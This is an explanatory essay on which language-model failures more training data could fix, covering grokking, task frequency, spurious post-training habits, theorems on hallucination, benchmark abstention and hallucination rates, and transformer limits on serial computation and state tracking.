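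Reasoning before answering recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that models had stored but couldn't recall directly, and helped especially with reversed questions. One likely reason is that a model can generate several candidates and check each in the direction it learned. If asked which band played its first concert at the Boardwalk club, it can list bands from Manchester and recall where each first played. Users then see the failure less often, but the original weakness in learning from text remains.

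### How a network moves from memorizing to a rule

The clearest case of data teaching a rule is clock arithmetic, which mathematicians call modular addition. On a 12-hour clock, eight hours after seven o'clock is three o'clock, so 7 + 8 = 3. In 2022, Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI trained small networks on part of the table for this kind of arithmetic and tested them on the rest. The networks soon got every training example right but nearly all the others wrong. After further training, sometimes a thousand times longer, they got the other examples right too. The researchers named this delayed generalization "grokking".

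Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out in 2023 what one such network had learned. It added numbers on a clock with 113 hours, and it trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It memorized the training pairs within about 1,400 passes, but only became good at new pairs after roughly 10,000. By then it was using a method that works for any pair:

1. Turn each number into a position on a circle. On a 12-hour clock, 7 is at 210° and 8 is at 240°.
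2. Combine the two angles with the standard formulas for sines and cosines. Here 210° + 240° = 450°, which is the same position as 90°.
3. Compare the result with the position of every possible answer, using the cosine of the difference. The cosine is 1 for the answer 3, which is at 90°, about 0.87 for 2 and 4, and −1 for 9.
4. Repeat with several circles on which the numbers go round at different speeds, and add up the scores. On a single 113-hour circle, the right answer would score 1 and its neighbors about 0.998, which is too close to be reliable. On a faster circle, the neighbors end up far apart.

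Nanda and colleagues found that the network developed the circular method gradually while still relying mostly on memorized answers, so the test score didn't show the change. The network then discarded the memorized answers, and the score jumped.

It discarded them because of weight decay, a common part of training that constantly shrinks a network's parameters. This favors whichever solution fits the data with the smallest parameters. Memorizing requires larger parameters with each additional pair, whereas the circular method requires about the same size for 1,000 pairs as for 10,000. Vikrant Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind reasoned in 2023 that there should be a critical amount of data above which the rule requires smaller parameters than memorizing. They also predicted, and confirmed, that a network that has already learned the rule goes back to memorizing if it continues training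 on too few examples.

More cases can teach a rule when one rule fits them all and there are enough of them to be hard to memorize. Both conditions hold in modular addition. Neither holds for bakery closing times, which no formula can state more briefly than a list. Ordinary facts and their reversals fall somewhere in between, because the link between "husband" and "wife" follows a rule but who married whom doesn't.

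### Why the share of the data matters

A large corpus contains many tasks, which compete for the model's capacity. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Larger Models Learn More* that a small model will therefore fail to learn some rare tasks even with unlimited data.

Huang and colleagues first argue from the scaling law, in which extra data shrinks the data term but not the term for model size. By Epoch AI's version of the formula, a model with one billion parameters and unlimited data would still have a loss 0.36 above the minimum. A model with 70 billion parameters would be only 0.16 above it after training on 1.4 trillion tokens. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the formula may not hold at such extremes. It also doesn't predict which tasks the small model would fail.

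One paper analyzed a simple network that learns several tasks and has room for a limited number of features, the pieces of information it extracts from its input. The paper proved that the best such network keeps the most useful features that fit. A feature's usefulness is how often its task occurs multiplied by how much the feature helps with that task.

Suppose one task makes up 95% of the data and another 5%, and the features of each task have strengths of 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The first four features of the common task then have a usefulness of 0.95, 0.24, 0.11 and 0.06. The best feature of the rare task has only 0.05. A network with room for four features will spend them all on the common task and learn nothing about the rare one. Ten times as much data in the same proportions won't change the ranking. There are two ways to get the rare task learned:

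| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Make room for a fifth feature | The network adds the best feature of the rare task |
| Raise the rare task's share to 15% | Its best feature rises to third place, so four features are enough |

The long-tail derivation left out this competition because it assumed that a model learns any pattern it sees often enough. Here, a task's frequency relative to other tasks also matters.

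Huang and colleagues then tested the idea on real language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters, trained on up to 210 billion tokens. They added two invented tasks to the training data, modular addition and a comparison task, using 100 random tokens in place of numbers. Each task had 10,000 possible pairs, and the models trained on half of them. The frequency of examples ranged from one every ten batches to about 1,000 per batch (a batch is the text a model processes before each update of its parameters).

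Larger models learned the tasks from less frequent examples than smaller ones needed, and they also got new pairs right. In modular addition, only the larger models with frequent examples showed grokking. Models learned the comparison task better from one example in every batch than from 100 examples every 100 batches, although the total was the same. Small models partly learned the task from each group of examples, then lost what they had learned as they trained on other text. Larger models kept more of it until the next group.

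These experiments support the claim about rare tasks in practice, but no experiment can test it with unlimited data. For that case, the evidence is the formula and the simplified network, which didn't improve even when the researchers trained it ten times longer. This is encouraging for developers, because increasing a task's share of the training data can be cheaper than building a larger model. It also fits the grammar results, where a small change in the mixture helped more than a huge increase in text, but it fits the caption results less well, since larger versions of OpenCLIP were no better at positions than smaller ones.

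### A number that was never there

A model can learn a rule from many cases and still fail to apply it to a kind of case missing from the data. In *Nothing from Something*, Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026) trained models on 10,000 sums such as "4 + 9 − 8 + 8 = 13", none of which had zero as a term or as the whole answer, though the symbol 0 appeared in answers such as 10 and 20. The models solved new sums with the digits 1 to 9 but failed when a sum included zero. Pretraining on ordinary English didn't help, and two existing models with a billion parameters also failed when they had to learn the digits as new symbols.

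Nothing in the training data showed that adding 0 leaves a number unchanged, and a person who had seen the symbol only in 10 and 20 might not guess it either. The experiments with other digits are more informative. The models handled a digit left out of training much better when it was in the middle of the range, such as 4 or 5, than when it was 0 or 9. Zeng and colleagues suggest that a model can fill a gap when it has seen similar digits on both sides, but has trouble going beyond the end of the range.

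With 64 sums involving zero in the training set, the model pretrained on English solved more than 60% of new ones, and with 1,024 it solved more than 90%. Those 1,024 examples are less than 4% of the more than 28,000 possible sums of this kind that include a zero, so the model had learned something general about zero, which it couldn't have worked out without any examples. The models that failed without examples in 2026 were small and answered without writing out any reasoning, so their failure is weak evidence about what the leading models could discover.

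### When data teaches the wrong rule

Added cases can also teach a rule that is too broad. In late 2025, when asked "Is 5+8=13?", Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5 said that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 13. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) collected many similar failures from leading models. They suspected that developers assemble post-training data from separate sets, each meant to teach one behavior, and that models also learn accidental features of each set.

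They could check this with Tülu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, because its developers published the training data. About 250 of the examples teach the model to reject false claims about inventions, such as the claim that James Watt invented the airplane. Tülu 3 learned to reject true claims in the same form and denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. It also tended to answer formally worded questions with computer code. In its training data, 85% of the roughly 2,000 uses of the formal word "elucidate" are in a set of programming exercises.

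Tülu 3 comes in versions with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, all trained on the same examples of good answers. Murray and colleagues measured three accidental habits in each version. All three versions had clearly learned the habits, and the smallest showed them most consistently. Later reinforcement learning strengthened some habits and weakened others, but didn't reliably remove them. A larger model can be better at learning a rare task, but when the data supports two rules equally well, size alone doesn't enable it to identify the one the developer meant.

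Better data helps here. When the researchers removed examples of rejecting false claims about inventions, or added examples of accepting true ones, the model rejected fewer true claims and still rejected more than 90% of false ones. The added examples worked because they showed the model when not to reject a claim, which more false claims about James Watt would not have done.

The same applies to the grammar experiment, where every added sentence followed one template. A developer who wants a model to learn a general rule should vary everything the rule doesn't depend on, and include cases that look similar but need a different answer. This takes more thought than collecting text, and the developer has to know in advance which wrong rules the model might learn.

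### Does each gap cost as much as the last?

Leandro von Werra, of the AI company Hugging Face, argues in *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier* that language models show no notable signs of generalization and learn whatever developers supply enough good data to teach. He attributes their success in programming to public archives that receive more than a billion code changes each year, and their progress in mathematics largely to specialized datasets of up to a trillion tokens. Science remains harder, in his view, because papers report results but omit most of the failed experiments and discussions behind them. He thinks even reinforcement learning may mainly serve to discover a skill once, after which other models can learn it from the first model's output.

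The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher bets $100 billion will flow into training data* reports that Andrew Ho left OpenAI to build datasets for biology and laboratory work because he thinks models generalize poorly and existing data barely covers most economically valuable skills. Adam Hunt, a researcher at Cambridge, expects models to become more specialized, improving at programming and mathematics while their language quality and simple logic stagnate or get worse. He is only about 40% confident in this forecast and says technical advances could prove him wrong.

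The history von Werra describes is accurate, but it would look much the same if models did generalize. Developers collected programming data and models became better at programming, which shows that the data helped. To show that it helped only with programming, he would need to measure its effect on tasks that no dataset targeted.

The natural reply is that skills overlap. Programming, mathematics and law all require keeping track of definitions and noticing exceptions, so a model that has learned to do this in one field should need fewer examples in the next. This also follows from Amodei's view that broad data makes models generalize. If so, each gap will still need its own dataset, but each dataset can be smaller than the last.

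The difference would be large over many gaps. Suppose closing the first gap takes 1,000 examples. If every other gap also takes 1,000, closing 200 gaps takes 200,000 examples. If each gap instead takes 5% fewer examples than the one before, closing all 200 takes only about 20,000, and the total would never exceed 20,000 however many more gaps the developer closed.

The zero experiment provides some support for the reply. Zeng and colleagues found that pretraining on English text, with numerals and arithmetic symbols removed, reduced the number of examples of zero the model needed by 48.5%, with an uncertainty range of 41% to 56%. That text contained no sums, so whatever the model gained from it was more general than arithmetic. But they compared pretraining with no pretraining. An untrained network has to learn even the most basic things about sequences of symbols, so a second trillion tokens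 could reduce the number of examples needed by much less than the first.

The reversal experiments, by contrast, suggest that added data taught only more cases, because models that learned 19,800 reversible facts did no better on the next 200. The grammar experiment is inconclusive because unrelated examples sometimes helped as much as related ones.

An experiment could settle the question for models of a given size. Researchers would choose skills that a model lacks, for example 50 of them, and teach them one after another, recording how many examples each skill takes to reach 80% accuracy on new problems. They would repeat this with the skills in different random orders, because the easy ones might otherwise come first or last. They would also train a control model on the same amount of unrelated text before teaching it each skill, so that longer training couldn't explain a drop in the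 number of examples needed. If that number stays flat from the first skill to the fiftieth, von Werra is right about these models. If it falls steadily, even across skills from different fields, the models are reusing what they learned.

AI companies could use their own records of how much data each new skill required to estimate whether earlier data reduces the amount needed for later skills, though they would have to separate that effect from the effect of larger models. Their total spending on data wouldn't be enough to tell, because a company might spend more each year either because each gap costs as much to close as the last or because gaps have become cheap enough to be worth closing by the thousands.

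## Would unlimited data end hallucination?

No rule connects a person's name with a birthday, so a model can learn a birthday only from text that states it. If a user asks for a birthday that isn't in the training data, the model can say that it doesn't know or make up a date. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. The model gave three different dates, none in the right season.

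Hallucination is the failure people most often call permanent. Marcus says he predicted in 2022 that more data alone wouldn't fix it. Several theorems now seem to support him, though they prove less than the titles of their papers suggest.

### Why good prediction produces made-up facts

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that a calibrated model that always answers must state falsehoods at a rate roughly equal to the fraction of facts that appear only once in its training data.

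A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days when she gives a 30% chance of rain. Kalai and Vempala apply the same idea to statements in a text. A model is calibrated if the statements to which it gives a certain probability appear in natural text with that probability on average. This is a weak requirement, since a forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every day also meets it.

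Suppose a corpus contains a million statements of people's birthdays. Of these, 200,000, or 20%, are the only mention of that person's birthday, and the other 800,000 repeat the birthdays of 100,000 better-known people.

1. Remove one statement at random. There is a 20% chance that its birthday no longer appears anywhere in the corpus. The next birthday statement that somebody writes therefore also has about a 20% chance of giving a birthday that the corpus lacks. Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate.
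2. A calibrated model writes such statements about as often as people do, so about 20% of its birthday statements give birthdays it has never seen.
3. Nothing in the corpus favors one date over another for these people. The model picks the right date about once in 365 attempts, so roughly 19.9% of all its birthday statements are false.

The 200,000 single mentions are only a way to estimate how much is missing. A large model could memorize them all and would still make up birthdays for people outside the corpus.

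Pretraining tends to produce calibrated models because poor calibration raises the loss. A model that assigned zero probability to birthdays missing from its training data would have an infinite loss when one appeared in new text. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining, and less so after reinforcement learning.

The proof assumes that the documents are independent samples from a world that doesn't change, that each contains at most one fact, and that none contains an error. The facts also have to be arbitrary, so that no unseen statement looks much more likely than the rest, and false possibilities have to far outnumber true ones. Errors in the training data would presumably cause more hallucinations. But Kalai and Vempala concede that other features of the real world could reduce them. For example, if someone eats the same lunch every day, a model can guess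 what they will eat tomorrow.

The theorem doesn't apply to arithmetic, because rules determine the answers. It also doesn't explain why models have often invented books and articles, since most real ones appear in many places. Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited storage capacity may be the cause.

### Recognizing a false statement and writing one

Kalai and colleagues extended the result in 2025 to models that respond to prompts and can say "I don't know". For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, they proved that with at least 99% probability:

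error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*w* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *m*

Here *s* is the share of single mentions, *w* is the number of wrong answers per question (364 for a birthday), *N* is the number of training examples and *m* is the model's miscalibration. With a million birthday statements, an *s* of 20% and perfect calibration, the guaranteed minimum error rate is only 7.7%. With a billion statements and the same *s*, it is 19%. The 2023 formula gives no guaranteed minimum for birthdays, because it subtracts 300 times the ratio of true to false statements, or 82 percentage points. It suits facts with far more wrong alternatives, such as who ate what for lunch, where and when.

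The 2025 paper derives this from a more general link between writing valid statements and recognizing them. Make a test set of half true statements and half random falsehoods, and use the model as a judge that accepts any statement to which it gives more than a certain probability. A falsehood that passes is one the model is fairly likely to write. Leaving out small corrections, the paper proves that:

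rate of writing errors ≥ 2 × rate of misjudging statements

If the model misjudges 10% of the test set, at least about 20% of what it writes is wrong.

This version also covers errors not caused by missing facts. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered two or three in each of ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out letter by letter and correctly counted one. If the two models had similar training data, as Kalai and colleagues assume, the improvement came from reasoning rather than extra text. Other errors come from the corpus itself. If many pages repeat the same conspiracy theory, adding more such pages will only reinforce it.

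### What more data does to the bound

A larger corpus gives second mentions to some facts that previously had only one, but it also brings in rarer facts that nobody had mentioned before. Suppose that birthdays follow the long-tail pattern that can produce smooth scaling curves, with the tail exponent of 1.5 used earlier. Each eightfold increase in data then multiplies the number of single mentions by only four:

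| Birthday statements in the corpus | Single mentions | Share of single mentions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 200,000 | 20% |
| 8 million | 800,000 | 10% |
| 64 million | 3.2 million | 5% |

Kalai and Vempala note that in datasets like this, the fraction of different items that appear exactly once often stays constant as the dataset grows. In the table, it is two-thirds of the different birthdays. But the bound depends on single mentions as a share of all mentions, which halves at each step. With unlimited data, this share would approach zero, although a heavier tail can make the approach extremely slow. At an exponent of 1.1, eight times as much data would lower the share only from 20% to about 17%.

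Under Kalai and Vempala's weaker assumptions, the proof also no longer guarantees hallucination once the number of documents is large enough compared with the number of plausible statements that haven't appeared in them (*Innovation*, 2026). This is a gap in the proof, and a model could still hallucinate just as often.

Some kinds of facts never run out, such as what people ate for lunch. Kalai and Vempala imagine that half of the posts about lunches could state something that no other post does. Doubling the archive of old posts wouldn't add any facts about tomorrow's lunches. Kalai and Vempala's theorem assumes an unchanging world, so it doesn't cover events after training, but these add to the problem. If one question in twenty is about such an event, a model that always answers from memory will get most of those questions wrong, however large its corpus was.

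### Saying "I don't know", or looking it up

Kalai and Vempala warn that their result doesn't make hallucination inevitable. The 2025 paper gives a simple counterexample, a program that never hallucinates because it answers only from a database and a calculator and otherwise says "I don't know." The program isn't calibrated in the theorem's sense, because it doesn't reproduce the mixture of statements that people write, but hardly anyone who asks a question wants that mixture.

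The bound therefore applies to base models, which have only been through pretraining, and to later versions that still answer the same way. Post-training can teach a model to decline when it is unsure. This does not require new facts, because other researchers have found that a model's internal activity and its answers to follow-up questions carry information about whether a statement is true.

A search tool can also reduce hallucination, because a model that can look up an obituary doesn't need to have memorized it. According to Kalai and Vempala, even a database built only from the training data can help, since a model can't store all of that data. But search doesn't help a model count the letters in a word, and when a search finds nothing, the model still has to either guess or decline to answer.

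Abstaining is simple, but models still guess, and Kalai and colleagues blame the tests that developers use to compare models. Suppose a model guesses at 1,000 birthdays it has never seen and gets about three right. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", guessing raises the model's score by about three points, and the roughly 997 wrong answers don't lower it. Of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining and one gave partial credit.

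"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence target in each question's instructions. With a target of 90%, a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses nine and "I don't know" scores zero. A model with 60% confidence should abstain, because answering would lose it three points on average (0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 9 = −3.0). At exactly 90%, answering and abstaining have the same expected score.

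This argument shows that developers have an incentive to produce models that guess, but it doesn't measure how many hallucinations the incentive causes. In July 2026, Anthropic reported a surprising number of cases in which Claude Opus 5 confidently stated an answer it was unsure of, which is consistent with the argument. Teaching the model more facts would make such cases rarer without changing how it behaves when it is unsure.

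### When models abstain

In *KGHaluBench* (2026), two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, each answered 38.8% of the questions correctly, but Llama hallucinated on 30% and Gemma on 58.7%. Llama abstained on 31%, and Gemma on less than 3%. Both models knew the same amount, so knowledge can't explain the difference. Too much caution is also a problem. GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined to answer about half of the questions.

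Whether a model abstains can also depend on the wording of the question. *PhantomBench* (2026) asked six models about concepts that don't exist. They hallucinated 33.4% of the time when asked what the concept meant, but only 16.2% of the time when asked whether it existed. So in many cases the models could recognize an invented term but explained it anyway. The models that abstained most on invented concepts also tended to abstain more on real ones.

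Obscure real topics can be harder for models than invented ones. *HalluHard* (2026) found that, on short questions about the arts and research, models were more likely to abstain when an item was completely fabricated and tended to struggle when it was real but niche. If this holds more widely, adding a little data about a topic could sometimes make hallucination worse. A name that appears on three pages of the training data may be familiar enough for the model to attempt an answer, even though those pages don't contain it.

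### Is hallucination inevitable for every program?

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) defines hallucination as any mismatch between a model's output and the correct output, and proves that no computable model can avoid it on every possible problem.

Arguments of this kind start with a list of all possible models. The correct answer to question 1 is defined to differ from model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 to differ from model 2's, and so on. Every model on the list then gets at least one question wrong. If the construction keeps returning to each model, every model fails infinitely often. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) proves a stronger version, in which there is one set of correct answers that every model gets wrong on infinitely many inputs, regardless of its architecture or training data.

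The correct answers in this proof are constructed only to make models wrong, and the proof doesn't show that anyone would ask those questions. It also has to count "I don't know" as a wrong answer, since otherwise a program that always said it would never hallucinate. Infinitely many failures can still be extremely rare. A program that is wrong only about the numbers 10, 100, 1,000 and so on fails infinitely often, but only nine times in the first billion numbers. The 2025 paper accepts the theorem but argues that hallucinations can still become too rare to matter.

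Some useful tasks are too hard for any practical program, such as decrypting a well-encrypted message without the key. A model can decline those too. Kalai and Vempala's bound matters more for everyday use, because it concerns how often a model is wrong about ordinary facts.

### How often current models are wrong

A single hallucination rate can be misleading, because a model can lower it either by knowing more or by answering less. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) tests recall of facts in fields such as law, health and software, without search. Its hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions that the model didn't get right. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. From the published figures, it is possible to work out roughly what two of the leading models did:

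| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 68% | 59% |
| Wrong | 22% | 5% |
| Abstained or partly right | 10% | 37% |
| Hallucination rate | 69% | 11% |
| Net score | 46 | 54 |

Claude gets more of the answers right, but it also gives more than four times as many wrong ones. Gemini 4 Argon, a Google model, has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%.

A low hallucination rate doesn't require much knowledge. On the test's previous version, Artificial Analysis found the lowest rate, 1%, in MiniCPM5-1B, which has only about a billion parameters. The model must have declined or partially answered nearly every question it couldn't answer correctly, which doesn't require extra training data.

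Scores on the test have risen quickly. In November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above zero, meaning they gave barely more right answers than wrong ones (Artificial Analysis, 2025). The top net score is now 54, on a harder set of questions.

The companies' own reports show both kinds of change. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that in tests without search, the model answered 60.1% of a set of difficult questions correctly and was unsure about 12.9%, which leaves 27% wrong. The older Claude Opus 4.6 got 41% right.

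By contrast, Anthropic reports that its later model Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 and gives both more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score is slightly lower.

OpenAI's figures are harder to interpret. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a test on conversations in which users had flagged factual errors. GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI chose these conversations because they tend to cause hallucinations, so the error rates are higher than in ordinary use. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, cites hallucination rates of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for Sol from the company's launch announcement. Two Stanford researchers told her that the system card gives barely any details of OpenAI's internal hallucination test, not even the number of questions. Without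 those details, outsiders can't tell whether Astra answered more questions correctly or declined to answer more often.

Search reduces errors but doesn't eliminate them. OpenAI's 2025 chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* shows that 4.5% of the factual claims by GPT-5 with reasoning were wrong, compared with 12.7% for the older o3. Both models could browse the web, so access to search doesn't explain the improvement.

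Invented software packages are a useful test because public registries list the real ones. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) found that five models invented between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned. In a similar 2024 study, the best model, GPT-4 Turbo, invented 3.59%. This shows that newer training data doesn't automatically lower the rate. The strongest models may still have improved, because the 2026 study tested none of them and included cheaper ones such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini. A program that checks each name against the registry before showing the answer would catch nearly all invented packages.

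### How much of the improvement came from data?

The gain most plausibly due to more data is in the share of questions that models answer correctly without search. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Pro scored 72.1% on SimpleQA Verified, a test of short factual questions, up from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But scores can also rise without more data, because a larger model can store more facts from the same corpus and reasoning can help a model recall facts it has stored. Artificial Analysis tentatively linked the high accuracy of xAI's Grok 4 to its size and the computing power used in pretraining. Moonshot AI's rewriting experiment is cleaner evidence that training text can raise such scores, though the rewritten text added no facts.

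Google DeepMind's other figures suggest that better use of search mattered at least as much. Between the same two Gemini models, errors fell by 35% on questions answered from memory and by 55% on questions answered with search. The Decoder's *FACTS benchmark shows that even top AI models struggle with the truth* puts the newer model's scores at 76.4% from memory and 83.8% with search, which implies that the older one missed about 36% in both cases. The two parts of the benchmark test different skills, so the gap between them doesn't directly measure what search adds.

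Adding facts after pretraining can even increase hallucination. Kalai and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Zorik Gekhman and others in which further training on new information lowered hallucination rates at first but later raised them.

The figures for Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Carbon allow a rough estimate of how much data it would take to fix the problem without other changes. When Claude doesn't answer correctly, it gives a wrong answer about 69% of the time and abstains the rest. If that rate stayed the same, its accuracy would have to rise from 68% to about 93% to bring its wrong answers down to Gemini's 5%. In the long-tail model with an exponent of 1.5, shrinking the unknown part that much would take more than 100 times as much data. Abstaining more often would reduce wrong answers without new facts, but users would lose some of the right answers that Claude now gets by guessing.

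## Which failures of reasoning and learning could survive unlimited data?

A model can fail even when its training data contains everything relevant. It may be unable to do enough computation before it answers, go wrong partway through a long problem, or fail to retain what it learns after its release. Researchers have proposed each of these as a limit that more data can't remove, as others have for hallucination. The evidence is far stronger for some than for others, and most can be worked around.

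### Too few steps before the answer

Most leading language models are transformers, neural networks that pass every token through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer can use what the layer below computed for that token and the earlier ones. The number of layers is the same for hard and easy questions, so a model can do only a fixed number of steps in a row before producing each token.

In a shell game with five cups in a row, a coin starts under the first. The cups in positions 1 and 2 are swapped, then those in 2 and 3, then those in 1 and 3. The coin moves to position 2, then to 3, then back to 1. Following it this way takes one step per swap. A faster method is to work out the combined effect of each pair of swaps, then of each pair of pairs, and so on, which takes ten rounds for 1,000 swaps and 20 for a million. The number of rounds still grows with the length of the game, but a model's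 number of layers is fixed.

Computer scientists study such limits with circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits can solve at every input length with a fixed number of layers and a number of gates that grows no faster than some power of the length. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) summarizes proofs that a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in TC⁰. The five-cup shell game is among the hardest problems in another class, NC¹. If NC¹ contains anything outside TC⁰, as most researchers believe, no transformer that answers immediately can solve shell games of every length. Unlimited data wouldn't remove this limit, because training data can change only the model's parameters, and the limit holds for every setting of them.

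Nobody has proved the conjecture that the two classes differ. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026), it is not even known whether TC⁰ contains every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning in time that grows no faster than some power of the input length.

The theorem is about handling shell games of every length, so it doesn't rule out a model that can handle every game anyone will ever play. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that transformers can solve some problems believed to lie outside TC⁰ if their depth grows with the logarithm of the input length. Doubling the length then requires only a few extra layers. Making the layers wider is much less effective, because the width would probably have to grow faster than any power of the length.

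Small models do fail in practice, even with unlimited data. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to combine long series of rearrangements of five items. They generated new problems at every training step, so the models never ran short of data. Shallow models that had to answer immediately mostly scored about 20%, the same as guessing. Adding the intermediate results as extra training targets, while still requiring an immediate answer, gave the models the information in a worked solution but didn't solve the problem. Only models that wrote out the intermediate results did the task well.

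### Why writing out the steps helps

Each token a model writes goes back in at the first layer, carrying a result that took all the layers to compute. In the shell game, a model can write "2, 3, 1", working out each number from the previous one and the next swap, so it needs to do at most one swap per pass.

How much this helps depends on how the length of the chain of thought grows with the input. Merrill and Sabharwal worked out most of the cases below, and *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* tightened the result for very short chains:

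| Growth of the chain | Example for a 1,000-token input | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|---|
| No chain | 0 steps | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Logarithmic | About 10 steps | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| Linear | About 1,000 steps | Any task that requires tracking a fixed set of possible states, including the shell game |
| Polynomial | Perhaps a million steps | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

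The results for linear and polynomial chains assume a slightly modified transformer, and Merrill and Sabharwal acknowledge that a polynomial number of passes through a large model is probably impractical. Chain of thought removes the limit in principle, but the time and money it requires grow with the size of the problem.

The chain helps only if it contains intermediate results. Earlier researchers had found that a model prompted to write only dots, one for each token a solution would need, did no better than a model that answered directly. Li and colleagues point out that their theory explains this, because a row of dots gives the next step nothing to work with. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) reports a similar test on small transformers trained from scratch. They were 100% accurate at every input length with a chain of thought, and their accuracy fell to chance when the researchers erased it.

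This may partly explain why o1 did so much better than GPT-4o at mathematics with almost the same loss. More text couldn't have given GPT-4o more steps before its answer, but training it to reason at length could.

### A solution can exist without training finding it

Theorems about what a transformer can compute show that suitable parameters exist, not that training will find them. For example, with enough numerical precision, a transformer can in theory tell whether a string of any length contains an even number of ones. But *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey, describes experiments in which transformers trained on this task failed on strings longer than those in training. As with three-digit addition, a method that works only at the training lengths fits the training examples as well as the general rule does.

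*Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) cites a more encouraging proof that, for transformers with chain of thought, an idealized learning procedure will learn the right rule if it is given every example of a certain length. The training methods developers actually use have no such guarantee.

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) compares theory with practice using StateBench, a test in which a model has to work out the final values of several variables after a long series of updates. The researchers trained small models, each with 275 million parameters, on series of 8 to 256 updates and tested them on up to 64,000. Some were transformers, and others were recurrent models, which carry a running summary from token to token. The researchers also tested four leading models: Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

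| Kind of update | Example | Best small transformer | Best small recurrent model | Leading models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set once | x = 4 | Works up to about 10 times the training length | Works at all lengths | Strong |
| Replace | x = 4, later x = 7 | Works up to about 10 times the training length | Works at all lengths | Strong |
| Increase | x = x + 5 | Fails well beyond the training length | Works at all lengths | Chance on long inputs |
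| Swap | x and y trade values | Doesn't fully learn even the training lengths | Works up to about 10 times the training length | Chance on long inputs |

The first two kinds are easier for transformers because a model can reread its input. If the last line that mentions x sets it to 7, the model only has to find that line. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) gives this as the main reason transformers are so successful despite being poor at tracking changes. Rereading doesn't help as much with swaps, because no single earlier line contains the answer.

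The leading models fell to chance on the two harder kinds when inputs reached between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. This is a weakness, but it doesn't show that they lack the rule, because a model that tracks every swap in writing has to write thousands of lines without a mistake. A short computer program would track the swaps perfectly.

A new design doesn't remove the weakness by itself either. A partly recurrent version of the open model Olmo 3 can in theory track any fixed set of states, but with seven billion parameters and ordinary pretraining, it scored no better than chance on swaps at any length. Much smaller recurrent models learned swaps from training data made for the task, so the right design and the right data were both necessary.

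Scores also depended on how familiar the format was. The researchers wrote the same problems in six formats, including computer code and spreadsheet cells. On the easiest kind of update, small pretrained models scored nearly 100% in a format resembling an established test of long-context recall, but close to chance in the spreadsheet format. A developer could therefore raise the score by adding spreadsheets to the training data without making the model better at tracking changes in general.

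### How small errors add up

Suppose a model has the same chance of a mistake at each step of a task, and a single uncorrected mistake ruins the result. With an error rate of 1%, the chance of completing 100 steps correctly is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. At 0.1%, it is 90%.

| Error per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

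A model with an error rate of 0.1% per step can do each step by any normal standard, yet it fails at 1,000-step tasks most of the time. If it makes a tenth as many errors, or catches nine out of ten before they matter, it can handle tasks ten times as long with the same reliability. A steep fall in success as tasks get longer can therefore come from rare errors, even if the model has learned every rule it needs.

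If small errors are the whole problem, the error rate per step should stay the same as tasks get longer, but it should rise if the model has learned a method that only works for short tasks.

### Unseen maps and longer routes

*Generalization in LLM Problem Solving* (Tong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested this with small transformers that had to find the shortest route between two points on a grid-shaped map. The models first trained on random walks on all the maps, which showed which points were connected. They then learned from examples of shortest routes on one map with 2,000 points. They had to give the whole route as a series of compass directions, without reasoning first.

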